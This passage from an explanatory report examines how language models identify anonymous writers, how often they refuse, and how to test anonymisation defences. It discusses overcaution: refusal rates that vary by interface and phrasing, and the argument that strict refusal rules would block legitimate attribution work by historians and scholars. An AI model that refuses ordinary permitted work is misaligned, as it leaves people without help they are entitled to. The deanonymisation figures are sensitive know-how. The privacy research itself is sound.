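Developers could also train models to refuse to identify writers. Staab and colleagues found that safety training in 2023 did not protect people from attribute inference. Models still rarely refuse to name authors. In Desai and colleagues' main tests, the two models that refused most often, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, did so for under 2% of documents.

Models can refuse more often. Fable gave no answer for 323 of the 1,258 Reddit comments when the researchers used it through Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, compared with 14 through Anthropic's programming interface. The usual reason given was that a wrong guess could harm someone.

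In a smaller comparison, refusals cut the number of wrong names by about half but the number of right ones by only a fifth. Out of 500 Reddit comments, Fable named someone for 480 through the programming interface and was right for 181. Through Claude Code, it named someone for 291 and was right for 145. The refusals therefore protect people from being wrongly named more than they protect the actual writers. With a differently worded request, right answers fell from 157 to 22, so the protection also depends heavily on how the user asks.

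A strict refusal rule would also block legitimate work. A historian may want to know who wrote an unsigned pamphlet, and a literary scholar may doubt the name on a book's cover, as happened with the fifteenth *Oz* book. A manager trying to find out who wrote an anonymous complaint is asking the same question. A model could answer questions about old or published works and refuse those about private messages, but it would often have to guess which kind of text it had.

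A ban on inferring traits would also prevent adversarial anonymisation, which needs a model to guess the writer's traits before another model can hide them. One company's rule does not affect other companies' models or open models that people run themselves.

### Judging a defence

A defence should be tested against the strongest model available, preferably not the one that did the rewriting. Staab and colleagues compared judges and found that weaker models such as GPT-3.5 caught fewer of the remaining clues, which made the text look safer than it was. GPT-4 also overrated its own rewrites by about 4% in the fifth round. Desai and colleagues did not try Fable 5.2 on the paraphrased texts, so their results probably understate the remaining risk.

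The tester should also assume that the reader knows about the defence and will try to undo it, as in the test where GPT-4o cleaned the text first.

Tests of a privacy method should also measure how much meaning is lost, because deleting the whole text would give perfect privacy. Automatic scores can miss serious losses. Wang and colleagues used BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure how similar the words of two texts are, with 1 for a near-identical pair. All their participants' rewrites scored above 0.8. Yet one participant took a comment about finding hidden spots downtown that were already all over Instagram and rewrote it as "People on social media know a lot of places." Asking people whether the rewrite still makes the writer's point is a better test.

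Finally, protection may not last. Staab and colleagues found that larger models were better anonymisers and suggest that defences can improve along with the threat. Better defences help with new texts, but a writer can't update copies of an earlier rewrite that other people have already made.

Desai and colleagues' Reddit results show how quickly a newer model could cancel out the benefit of paraphrasing. Paraphrasing cut Opus's accuracy at naming the writers of comments from 16.8% to 10.4%. Fable, released less than two months after Opus, named the writers of 31.1% of the original comments. If paraphrasing reduced Fable's accuracy by the same proportion, it would still name about 19%, more than Opus did without paraphrasing.

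A tester can check whether a defence is likely to work against future models by using an older model to decide what to hide, then measuring how much the newest one can still infer. If the newest model infers much that the older one missed, the defence probably won't last.
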